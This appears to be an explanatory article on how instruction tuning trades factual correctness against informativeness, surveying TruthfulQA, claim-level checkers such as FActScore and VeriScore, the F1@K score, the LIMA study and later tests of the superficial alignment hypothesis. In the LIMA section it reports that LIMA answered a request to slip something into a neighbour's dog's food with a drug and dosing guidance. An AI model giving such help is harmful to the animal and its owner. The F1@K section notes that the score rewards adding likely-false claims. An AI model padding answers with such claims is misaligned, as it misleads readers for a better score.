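# Correctness and informativeness in instruction tuning

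## How correctness and informativeness are defined and measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People who ask it questions want answers that are correct and informative, meaning that they contain enough to be useful. Instruction tuning trains a raw language model to respond to requests, mostly by showing it full, useful answers. Several groups of researchers have asked whether models trained this way also get a larger share of their statements wrong. Their findings depend partly on how they measure correctness and informativeness.

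### From base model to assistant

Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. In the first, called pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of raw text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next fragment. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

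In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses and train the base model further to produce the response when it receives the instruction. Many papers call this supervised fine-tuning. In the third stage, preference optimisation, people, or a scoring model that stands in for them, mark some answers as better than others, and the training makes the better kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generates answers during training and the scoring model's ratings serve as rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without rewards. Papers divide these stages slightly differently. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, count supervised fine-tuning as the first stage of RLHF, while Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026),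 in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, treat preference alignment as a separate step that follows it.

None of these stages optimises for truth itself. Amatya and colleagues point out that standard RLHF does not focus on factuality. Pretraining favours likely text, including popular errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer that is likely given the training text an "imitative falsehood". For example, in the paper's tests, GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020, answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis.

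### True answers that tell the reader little

If answers were scored only for correctness, "No comment" would get full marks because it is never false. So would the statement that Paris is on the earth, an example from *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022).

Lin and colleagues scored answers separately for truthfulness and informativeness. Their test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics, and they wrote the questions so that some people would answer falsely. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" counts as truthful, as does a true but irrelevant statement. A model that answered every question with "No comment" would score 100% on truthfulness. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. Lin and colleagues loosely compare the two scores to precision and recall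 in information retrieval, where precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant items that are retrieved.

These results are from 2021, and the models are long out of date. The person who served as the human baseline gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, scored 58% and 21%. More than a third of its answers were true but uninformative, and another 42% were informative but false. Larger models were generally less truthful and more informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

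Changing the prompt alone can greatly shift a model's balance between correctness and informativeness. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, propose 200 prompts. They scored the prompts on 100 TruthfulQA questions and tested the best on the remaining 717, using automated graders for truth and information.

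| Prompt selected for | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 95% | 22% | 17% |
| Information | 62% | 81% | 43% |

The prompt that scored highest on truth told the model to answer truthfully but to refuse questions it considered irrelevant. Prompts of this kind got high truth scores through answers such as "No comment". The model's informative answers were also more often true, at about 77% (17 out of 22) under the truth prompt compared with 53% (43 out of 81) under the information prompt. But the truth prompt produced fewer than half as many answers that were both true and informative. Comparisons of a model before and after tuning have to account for its willingness to answer, because a change in willingness alone can shift the share of true statements.

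One remedy is to combine the scores. Li and colleagues multiply truthfulness by informativeness, so a model that always refuses scores zero. Their method shifts a model's activations during generation in a direction that they found to be associated with true answers. On Vicuna, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, the shift raised truthfulness from 55.6% to 88.6% and the product from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the product by truthfulness shows that informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%, a drop that can't be seen from the product alone. On the LLaMA base model, the product rose and then fell as they made the shift stronger.

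Refusal is the extreme case of an uninformative response, but true answers also differ in how specific they are. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) illustrates this with three correct answers to where Barack Obama was born, each more specific than the last: "the United States", "Honolulu" and the name of the hospital. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) uses an idea from logic to put refusal and vagueness on one scale. It treats a claim as the set of possible situations in which the claim would be true. A vaguer claim allows more situations, so it is less likely to be wrong, and abstention allows all of them.

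*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) scores answers along this scale using 12,452 factual questions, each with a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the list might be the Barbican Centre (level 1), London (level 2) and the UK (level 3). An answer is accurate if it matches any level. If its most specific match is at level i, its informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where λ sets how fast informativeness drops from one level to the next. With λ at 0.5, the three levels score 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

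Yona and colleagues found that models under standard decoding tend to give specific answers that are often wrong. In December 2023, they asked ChatGPT for Mark Bils's birth date, and it gave three different full dates, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958. Their alternative method draws several answers from the model and keeps what they have in common, in this case "1958". On questions scored at several levels of detail, this raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, which shows that the models had correct but less specific information that their standard answers missed.

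Cohen and colleagues built the same trade-off into training. Their reward is 1/√j for a correct answer at level j, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model certain of a level-4 answer would earn 0.5 for it, so it should try a level-1 answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Training can raise both accuracy and informativeness. On the questions of Yona and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness from 53.4 to 64.2. Without training, a prompt asking the model to give the most informative answer it could, and to abstain when it did not know, raised accuracy to 71.2% but produced less than half of the gain in informativeness.

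### Checking long answers claim by claim

A page of biography can't be checked against a list of acceptable answers the way a short answer can, and it usually mixes true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's individual sentences contained both. They therefore split each text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and measured the share that a chosen source supports. These units are better called "atomic claims", since some of them are false.

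Min and colleagues had models write biographies and had people check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5% on precision, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which adds a search engine, 71.5%. The number of claims per biography rose in the same order, from 26.3 to 34.7 to 40.8, so more detail need not mean lower precision, at least across different systems. The score excludes refusals (ChatGPT declined to write about roughly one person in seven) and gives every claim equal weight. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score higher by abstaining often or writing less.

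Two later tools, SAFE and VERISCORE, extend the method beyond biographies. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extracts claims, rewrites each to make sense alone, drops those it classes as irrelevant and checks the rest with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracts everything, including opinions and figures of speech, and splits sentences too finely. From one sentence about Longwood House, it produced separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Such splitting changes both the number of claims and the share that pass.

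VeriScore works as follows:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with the neighbouring sentences as context, and extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.
2. Each claim becomes a Google query, which returns up to ten results.
3. A language model labels the claim supported or unsupported by those results.

In 360 comparisons of the extracted lists, human raters preferred SAFE's only 26 times.

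A claim labeled "unsupported" may still be true. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim. Song and colleagues then combined the contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". A precision of 55% by this measure is therefore compatible with an actual error rate much lower than 45%, and a model that writes about obscure subjects will appear less accurate than it is. The same caution applies to every later result that relies on a search-based checker.

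### Precision, detail level and F1@K

Suppose an answer contains T atomic claims, of which S have support. Its factual precision is

P = S/T.

S itself is the detail level, the number of supported claims. To reward detail without rewarding endless length, SAFE and VeriScore set a budget K, the number of supported claims that counts as enough, and define recall as

R@K = min(1, S/K).

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), and is zero when no claim is supported. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its inputs, so a long answer with very poor precision still scores low.

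In a hypothetical example, a checker that makes no mistakes checks two answers to the same question. Answer A makes 10 claims, 9 of which are true, and answer B makes 30 claims, 24 of which are true.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (S) | 9 | 24 |
| False claims | 1 | 6 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Recall at K = 20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| F1@10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

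Response A has higher precision than response B, but B scores much higher on F1@20, even though it contains six false claims and A contains only one. On F1@10, A scores slightly higher. Both rankings are valid, since a doctor checking a dose could reasonably prefer A and a student who wants an overview could reasonably prefer B.

While S is below K, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true exceeds S/(T + K). For answer A at K = 20, that threshold is 9/30, or 30%. Training a model on this score therefore rewards it for adding some claims that are more likely false than true, until S reaches K. For answer B, where S has already passed K, the threshold is about 80%.

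The score therefore depends heavily on K, which researchers choose by convention. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all the responses in a domain, which makes one model's recall depend on how much the other models wrote. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses the median number of supported claims, and labels precision "factuality" and recall "helpfulness". Amatya and colleagues use K = 20 for biographies. The effect on rankings can be large. In the SAFE results reported by *HalluLens* (2025), Claude-3 Haiku, a small 2024 model, had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Raising K to 178 lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score to 66.4.

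Recall at a budget also counts supported claims without checking whether the reader needed them, a weakness that Amatya and colleagues examined in 2026. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces the budget with a list of relevant facts, drawn from documents retrieved for the question, and measures how many of those facts the answer covers. Other studies instead have a person or an AI judge (a language model used as a grader) choose the more helpful of two answers. These ratings may or may not take accuracy into account.

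Plotting correctness against informativeness shows more than any single score. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) plots factuality, the share of facts that are correct, against the number of facts for a model under different instructions and after special training. At a factuality of roughly 0.9, the trained model gave more facts on average than the same model with instructions alone. Training therefore improved the curve itself, whereas cutting doubtful claims only moves a model along its existing curve.

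### Truth, faithfulness and honesty

All of these scores measure truth about the world, or agreement with a reference source that approximates it. Faithfulness is agreement with a text that the user supplies. If a report says a bridge opened in 1973 when it really opened in 1937, a summary that repeats 1973 is faithful but false. Silently correcting the date would make the summary true but unfaithful. *HalluLens* distinguishes another standard, agreement with the model's training data. A model that names last year's office-holder may match its training data and still be wrong today. Researchers use "hallucination" for failures of all these kinds, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which standard it is based on.

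Honesty here means that the confidence an answer expresses matches the model's own uncertainty. It is hard to measure because we can't directly observe what information a model contains. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on LLaMA's internal activations to tell true answers from false ones. The classifiers' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy at answering the questions, so the activations contained information about the truth that the model's answers did not express. TruthfulQA cannot detect this gap because it counts "No comment" as true even when the model in some sense has the answer.

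Expressed doubt is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues note that "I think there is an 80% chance" may report the model's confidence, which can differ from how often it is right. A model can be honest about its confidence and still be badly wrong, or be right without being honest. If one of the three birthdays ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils had happened to be correct, a fact-checker would have passed it, even though the answer gave an exact date when the model had learned only the year.

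## The LIMA experiment and what its ratings measured

By early 2023, developers were tuning language models on datasets of millions of examples and then training them further on people's preferences. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 examples and no preference optimisation. Alignment here means fitting a model to its users' tasks and preferences. People often judged LIMA's answers as good as those of products with far more training. The examples were mostly long and detailed, so the study is directly relevant to whether training a model to give fuller answers makes them less correct. However, Zhou and colleagues did not count how many statements in LIMA's answers were true.

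### The 1,000 examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted the prompts to vary and the responses to share the style of a helpful assistant. They measured length in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes and generates.

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
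| Reddit, short fiction | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the research team | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |

The team took high-scoring questions from 174 of Stack Exchange's question-and-answer communities and kept the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. For wikiHow, a moderated site of how-to articles, they used the title as the prompt and the article as the response. They picked the Reddit stories by hand from the most popular posts in a forum where people write fiction to a given premise. The last 50 examples are lightly edited tasks, such as summarising, from an existing research collection.

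An automatic filter removed Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers written in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. The team also removed links and images but kept lists and blocks of code. These rules all concern form, and the closest things to a check on accuracy were the votes on Stack Exchange and the moderation on wikiHow. However, the team used Reddit's general question forum only for test prompts, because the top answers there are not necessarily reliable.

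The length rule excludes brief answers, even correct ones. The rule against "I" and "my" also excludes any answer containing "I think" or "I'm not sure", so the remaining answers probably express less doubt than typical Stack Exchange answers. Zhou and colleagues included 13 toxic or malicious prompts with responses that fully or partly refuse the request, but they describe no examples meant to teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something.

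The dataset has few examples, but the responses average about 685 tokens each, based on the figures in the table. The wikiHow articles supply more than half of the response text.

### Training and the choice of checkpoint

The base model was Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues ran through the examples 15 times in batches of 32, for roughly 470 parameter updates. They cut any text longer than 2,048 tokens and put a special marker at the end of each turn to teach the model where to stop. To limit overfitting, they used dropout, which randomly disables some of a network's connections during training, at rates that rose from zero in the bottom layer to 30% in the top one.

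Developers often decide when to stop training by watching perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Rising perplexity usually means the model has started to memorise its examples. On 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, LIMA's perplexity rose during training, but so did the quality of its answers as graded by ChatGPT. The team saw similar trends in smaller LLaMA models. They therefore ignored perplexity and used 50 development prompts to choose a checkpoint, or saved version of the model, by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data.

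The rise in perplexity is not evidence that the answers became less true, because a model that consistently writes in one style will predict other people's answers poorly whether or not its own are correct. But the team chose the model by hand, so their impression of answer quality influenced which one was selected before the main evaluation began.

### How people rated the answers

The test had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from members of the team who had not written the training prompts. The two groups of writers on the team were supposed to work separately, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between them. Each model gave one answer per prompt. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and chose the better one, or said neither was significantly better.

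The team compared LIMA with five systems, all now long out of date. They made Alpaca 65B by tuning LIMA's base model, LLaMA, on 52,000 examples that other researchers had generated automatically. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The others were the April 2023 versions of Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4. The team repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge. All figures are percentages.

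| LIMA against | LIMA better | Neither | Other better | LIMA equal or better | LIMA equal or better, GPT-4 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 83 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 77 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 53 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 34 |

The paper's abstract gives the "equal or better" figures for GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003. *MetaAI*, a critique subtitled "less is less for alignment" on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that this wording groups ties with wins, and that a tie meant only that the rater saw no significant difference. The objection is fair. Excluding ties, LIMA won 24% of its comparisons with GPT-4 and 31% of those with Claude.

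LIMA's win over Alpaca is clear, but its result against DaVinci003 is much less so. If each prompt received one judgement, the 9-point gap between LIMA's wins and losses against DaVinci003 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, as does its 9-point deficit against Bard.

Zhou and colleagues say GPT-4's judgements showed largely the same trends as the human ones. But GPT-4 judged LIMA more favorably than people did against the two weaker systems, and less favorably against the three stronger ones. The team also measured agreement between judges on 50 shared examples, giving half a point when only one of the two judges called a tie. Agreement was 82% between crowd workers and 78% between crowd workers and GPT-4.

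The team also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 50% excellent and 38% a pass, and failed the other 12% for not meeting the prompt's requirements. Seven of the 50 prompts asked for a kind of response that had no related example in the training data. The team added 13 more prompts like these. They rated 45% of the 20 answers excellent and failed 20%.

Refusals were less dependable. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user asked how to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended Benadryl and gave dosing guidelines.

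### What "less is more" means here

LIMA beat Alpaca, which had the same base model and 52 times as many training examples. The comparison can't show whether dataset size produced the win, because the datasets also differ in where their examples came from, how carefully people selected them, and how long they are. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, found that LIMA's training examples were more than twice as long on average as even the 1,000 longest in Alpaca.

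To separate the factors, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time. They used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and generated five answers to each test prompt, which ChatGPT graded for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Three of the training sets had 2,000 examples each.

| Training data | Prompts | Responses | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | Varied | High quality | 3.83 |
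| wikiHow | All "how to" | High quality | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | Varied | Mixed quality | 3.33 |

The team attributes the gap in scores between the models trained on filtered Stack Exchange and wikiHow data to prompt diversity, but concedes that the two sites may differ in other ways. In LIMA's own data, for example, the wikiHow responses were more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones. The wikiHow model still scored lower, so longer training answers do not guarantee a higher score.

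LIMA's evidence that data quality matters is the half-point gap in ratings between models trained on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange data. The filter selected answers by length and style as well as votes. The unfiltered set could contain short answers that the filter excluded, and ChatGPT's grading instructions favoured detail, so some of the gain may reflect fuller answers rather than better ones.

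Only one ablation varies quantity alone. The team trained models on filtered Stack Exchange sets, doubling the size in steps from 2,000 examples to 32,000. The grades stayed roughly level across this 16-fold increase, so adding examples of the same kind brought no gain and no harm that the grader could detect. However, the grades measured helpfulness, and they could have stayed flat while accuracy rose or fell.

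In other parts of the study, extra examples helped when they taught a kind of response that the earlier data lacked. LIMA's training data contained no conversations with several turns, and in 10 test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team retrained it with 30 added dialogues, it failed on one of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%. Adding six examples with formatting requirements greatly improved its answers to prompts that specified a structure. In the 7B experiments, training was also more stable with at least 2,000 examples than with 1,000.

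Despite its title, the study therefore shows only that a small curated dataset can beat a much larger uncurated one, not that fewer examples are better in themselves. *LIMIT* (Jha et al., 2023) likewise found that 1,000 to 6,000 examples were enough for good results, both on conventional language benchmarks and with AI judges.

### What the raters and the grader looked for

On the comparison form, the team asked crowd workers to imagine that they had a super-intelligent AI assistant and needed help with the question, then to choose the answer that best satisfied their needs. The team also asked them to put themselves in the place of the person who wrote the prompt. The form included no instruction to check facts and no place to record an error.

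A rater who noticed a false statement could still have counted it against the answer, so the preferences may partly reflect accuracy, but only where the rater knew the subject or looked it up. The 82% agreement between crowd workers doesn't show that they caught errors, since two people who miss the same mistake can also agree. Many prompts also had little to do with facts. The examples Zhou and colleagues print include requests for a stand-up routine and for advice about a crush on a colleague.

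One of the printed conversations shows how an error can enter when a user asks for more detail. LIMA had written a short essay about a time traveller who goes to see the first Moon landing, and the user asked for a version that described the scene. The new version was much more vivid, giving the time of the landing and saying that Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the Moon at "precisely 10:56 p.m.", followed by Neil Armstrong. Armstrong was first, as LIMA's opening reply had implied. The essay was fiction, and one error does not show how often LIMA was wrong. But the shorter version did not contain this error, and a rater comparing the two for satisfaction might well have preferred the longer one.

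The six-point scale in the ablations came with a written description of each grade, which in shortened form reads:

| Grade | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant, unclear or incomplete, with nothing useful |
| 2 | Somewhat relevant, but gives only partial information |
| 3 | Relevant, clear and complete, but may lack detail or explanation |
| 4 | Also detailed, with additional information, but somewhat repetitive |
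| 5 | Also offers insights or analogies, but is poorly organised |
| 6 | Detailed, insightful and in a logical order, with headings, bullet points or numbered lists |

None of the six descriptions mentions accuracy. Several use the word "useful", and a judge could reasonably decide that false information is not useful, but this is not in the instructions. A short answer that is correct and complete fits grade 3, while a long, well-organised answer with several false claims can fit grade 6 if ChatGPT misses or ignores the errors. The scale favours B, the longer of the two hypothetical answers compared earlier, for its detail. It has no explicit penalty that would change this result if half of B's claims were false.

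The team's own grading of 50 answers has a similar gap. An answer passed if it met the prompt's requirements, but the team did not specify whether a factual mistake would make it fail.

*MetaAI* criticises the study for running no benchmark tests, and suggests TruthfulQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge. In the comments, one reader objected that tuning was very unlikely to raise MMLU scores anyway. Another considered human evaluation better than most benchmarks, partly because the way TruthfulQA's questions were selected makes its results hard to interpret. Both objections have some merit, and TruthfulQA would not have measured the factual precision of long answers. But the study still lacked a separate measure of accuracy, and its preference results are compatible with LIMA's precision being higher than Alpaca's, lower or the same. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness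 with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) later used LIMA's data in experiments that score both truthfulness and helpfulness.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the many kinds of text it can already produce is the kind a helpful assistant would write. They infer that a rather small set of examples should be enough for tuning, and they take LIMA's ratings as strong support for the hypothesis.

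The ratings support part of the paper's claim. LIMA wrote a detailed marketing plan for a coffee shop although its 1,000 examples contained no marketing plans, so that ability probably came from pretraining.

The comparisons with commercial systems don't show how much RLHF contributes, because DaVinci003, Bard, Claude and GPT-4 all had different base models from LIMA's. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 and its losses to GPT-4 could reflect differences in pretraining as well as tuning. A direct test would apply RLHF to LLaMA 65B, LIMA's base model, and compare the result with LIMA, but the team did not do this.

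The hypothesis also lacks precise definitions of "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats", as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Critics have used this vagueness to argue against it, citing tasks on which models keep improving with much more tuning. In their own version, Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information one must add to a pretrained model for it to reach a given score on a task, and they include the scoring rule in the task's definition. By that definition, LIMA is evidence about producing answers that raters prefer. Producing answers whose claims are true is a different task, which might need more or different examples.

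Preference ratings also cannot rule out that tuning changed the claims in the model's answers. If tuning on long, confident answers had taught LIMA to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible details, raters who didn't check those details could have given it the same scores.

Tuning could make a model's answers less accurate even if the hypothesis is entirely correct. An assistant's format partly determines how many specific claims its answers make and how often they express doubt. A base model that has learned only the year of someone's birth may produce a false date after tuning teaches it to give full dates in biographies. A larger share of its statements would then be false, even though its knowledge was unchanged.

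## Later tests of whether tuning teaches only style

Zhou and colleagues concluded from LIMA that about 1,000 good examples are enough to tune a model and that tuning teaches style rather than knowledge. Other researchers have since tested both conclusions, partly with scores that don't depend on anyone's preference.

### How far small datasets go

*Long Is More for Alignment* replaced LIMA's careful selection with a single rule, which was to take the 1,000 longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000 examples. It tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on them and compared the result with the same base model tuned on LIMA's data. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on the longest responses in 46.3% of comparisons and those of the LIMA-trained model in 28.3%. Few of the 1,000 examples would have passed the quality filter of an earlier project, which kept only Alpaca examples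 scoring at least 4.5 out of 5. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most of the 1,000 a score of 3.5.

AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the team checked whether length alone explained the result. The two models' answers were about equally long. When the team forced models trained on other Alpaca data to write more, the judges still preferred the model trained on the longest responses. People told to ignore length also preferred it to a model trained on all of Alpaca, in 71.0% of 425 judgements. Presentation had a large effect. The team had GPT-3.5-Turbo improve the structure and detail of the 1,000 responses while keeping their content. The tuned model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 3.2% to 6.0%, although its answers became slightly shorter.

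The team also ran four standard tests of knowledge, commonsense and truthfulness. The base model averaged 53.1%, the model tuned on LIMA's data 55.9%, and the one tuned on the rewritten long responses 56.4%. The team assumes that all three had the same factual knowledge and that tuning taught the latter two to apply it better. The scores show no sign that training on long answers damaged the model's recall, but these tests don't measure how many false claims it makes when it writes a full page.

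*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the small-dataset approach to mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of its style. A model tuned on 817 worked solutions scored 57.1% on AIME, a difficult school competition, and 94.8% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Earlier models tuned on about 100 times as much data had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. Building the small dataset still took considerable effort, because the team selected the 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, using other models to discard the easier ones.

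Ye and colleagues say that a few examples can bring out sophisticated reasoning only if pretraining has already given the model thorough knowledge of the field and the examples show it how to use long chains of reasoning. Such chains help less with facts than with arithmetic, because a model can't work out a birth date it never learned.

### Where more examples keep helping

The main evidence against LIMA's conclusions comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on sets of up to 10,000 examples and tested them on maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D,

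P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by about the same factor, and 1,000 examples were not enough to reach the limit.

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

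Another of their experiments shows that a judge can strongly prefer the answers of a less accurate model. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. On the questions that combine facts, GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on such questions, which was also more accurate, by 57% to 20%.

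Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3's training data ended. For each event, they wrote one direct question, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and one that required a further step, such as who that artist's father is. They then trained the base model and a version already tuned to answer multi-step questions on the events, and compared the two models before and after this training.

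| | Direct questions (%) | Two-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 12 |
| Tuned on multi-step questions | 32 | 27 |
| Base model, then trained on the events | 65 | 37 |
| Tuned on multi-step questions, then trained on the events | 81 | 55 |

The high scores on direct questions partly reflect memorisation, because the training used the same questions. The two-step questions are a fairer test, and the tuned model's score on them doubled. Tuning can therefore add facts that a model can use. However, invented details about the events remained a major cause of wrong answers, according to GPT-4o's analysis.

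The first two rows of the table show a different effect. Tuning on multi-step questions raised direct accuracy from 8% to 32% without supplying any information about the events. The additional correct answers must have come from what the model had already learned or from better guesses.

### Prompts in place of tuning

If tuning only selects a format, a good prompt should be able to select it too. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called URIAL, which leaves the base model unchanged and puts about 1,000 tokens of text before each question. The text contains a description of a helpful, honest assistant and three sample exchanges. Two of the sample answers address the question warmly, list detailed points and end with a summary. GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5 the factuality, depth and several other qualities of answers to 800 instructions.

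| Base model | Method | Factuality | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Plain examples in the prompt | 3.56 | 2.67 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 4.16 | 3.88 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B | Tuned (Llama-2-chat) | 4.26 | 3.91 | 247 |
| Mistral-7B | URIAL | 4.50 | 4.18 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B | Tuned (Mistral-Instruct) | 4.29 | 3.89 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL | 4.65 | 4.30 | 171 |
| Llama-2-70B | Tuned (Llama-2-chat) | 4.54 | 4.28 | 258 |

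On the two stronger base models, the prompt scored higher than tuning on both qualities. On Llama-2-7B, replacing plain examples with URIAL more than doubled the length of the answers and raised their scores for both factuality and depth. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fuller answers are always less accurate, because GPT-4 rated each answer as a whole, and a judge that misses errors may rate detailed answers as more factual. Lin and colleagues note that models may still need tuning for coding and mathematics.

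"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" also compared Llama-2-chat's answers, token by token, with what the base model would have chosen given the same preceding text. Llama-2-chat's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", and the differences were largest near the start of an answer. Names, weights and similar facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

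This agreement is less direct evidence for the hypothesis than the percentages suggest, because the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written, which already steered it toward a particular kind of answer. If the tuned model starts a list of five points, the base model may match it on almost every token of the fifth point, even though on its own it would have stopped after two. High agreement also doesn't show that a claim is true, since both models may give the same wrong date.

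Tuning sometimes seems to make knowledge harder to retrieve. Asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly named Meta, but Mistral-Instruct answered that the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues interpret this as forgetting. They also cite earlier work in which tuning Llama-13B on a set of machine-written instructions lowered its score on the MMLU exam from 42.5 to 30.3. The same kind of training raised average scores in *Long Is More for Alignment*, so the choice of tuning data matters.

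### Measuring the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the stylistic part of tuning from the rest. A language model's layers convert the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts those numbers into a score for every possible next token. The team trained an adjustment to the final layer of the Llama-2 base model, keeping everything else fixed, to match Llama-2-chat's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. The adjustment can change which tokens score highly, but not how the earlier layers process the text. They define superficial knowledge as what this adjustment captures.

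The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved and the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

| | GSM8K, 7B | TruthfulQA, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 34 | 6.6 | 23 |
| URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 41 | 17.7 | 50 |
| Tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8 | 42 | 11.4 | 51 |
| Final layer adjusted | 14.0 | 66 | 22.6 | 55 |
| Llama-2-chat | 23.0 | 68 | 32.4 | 71 |

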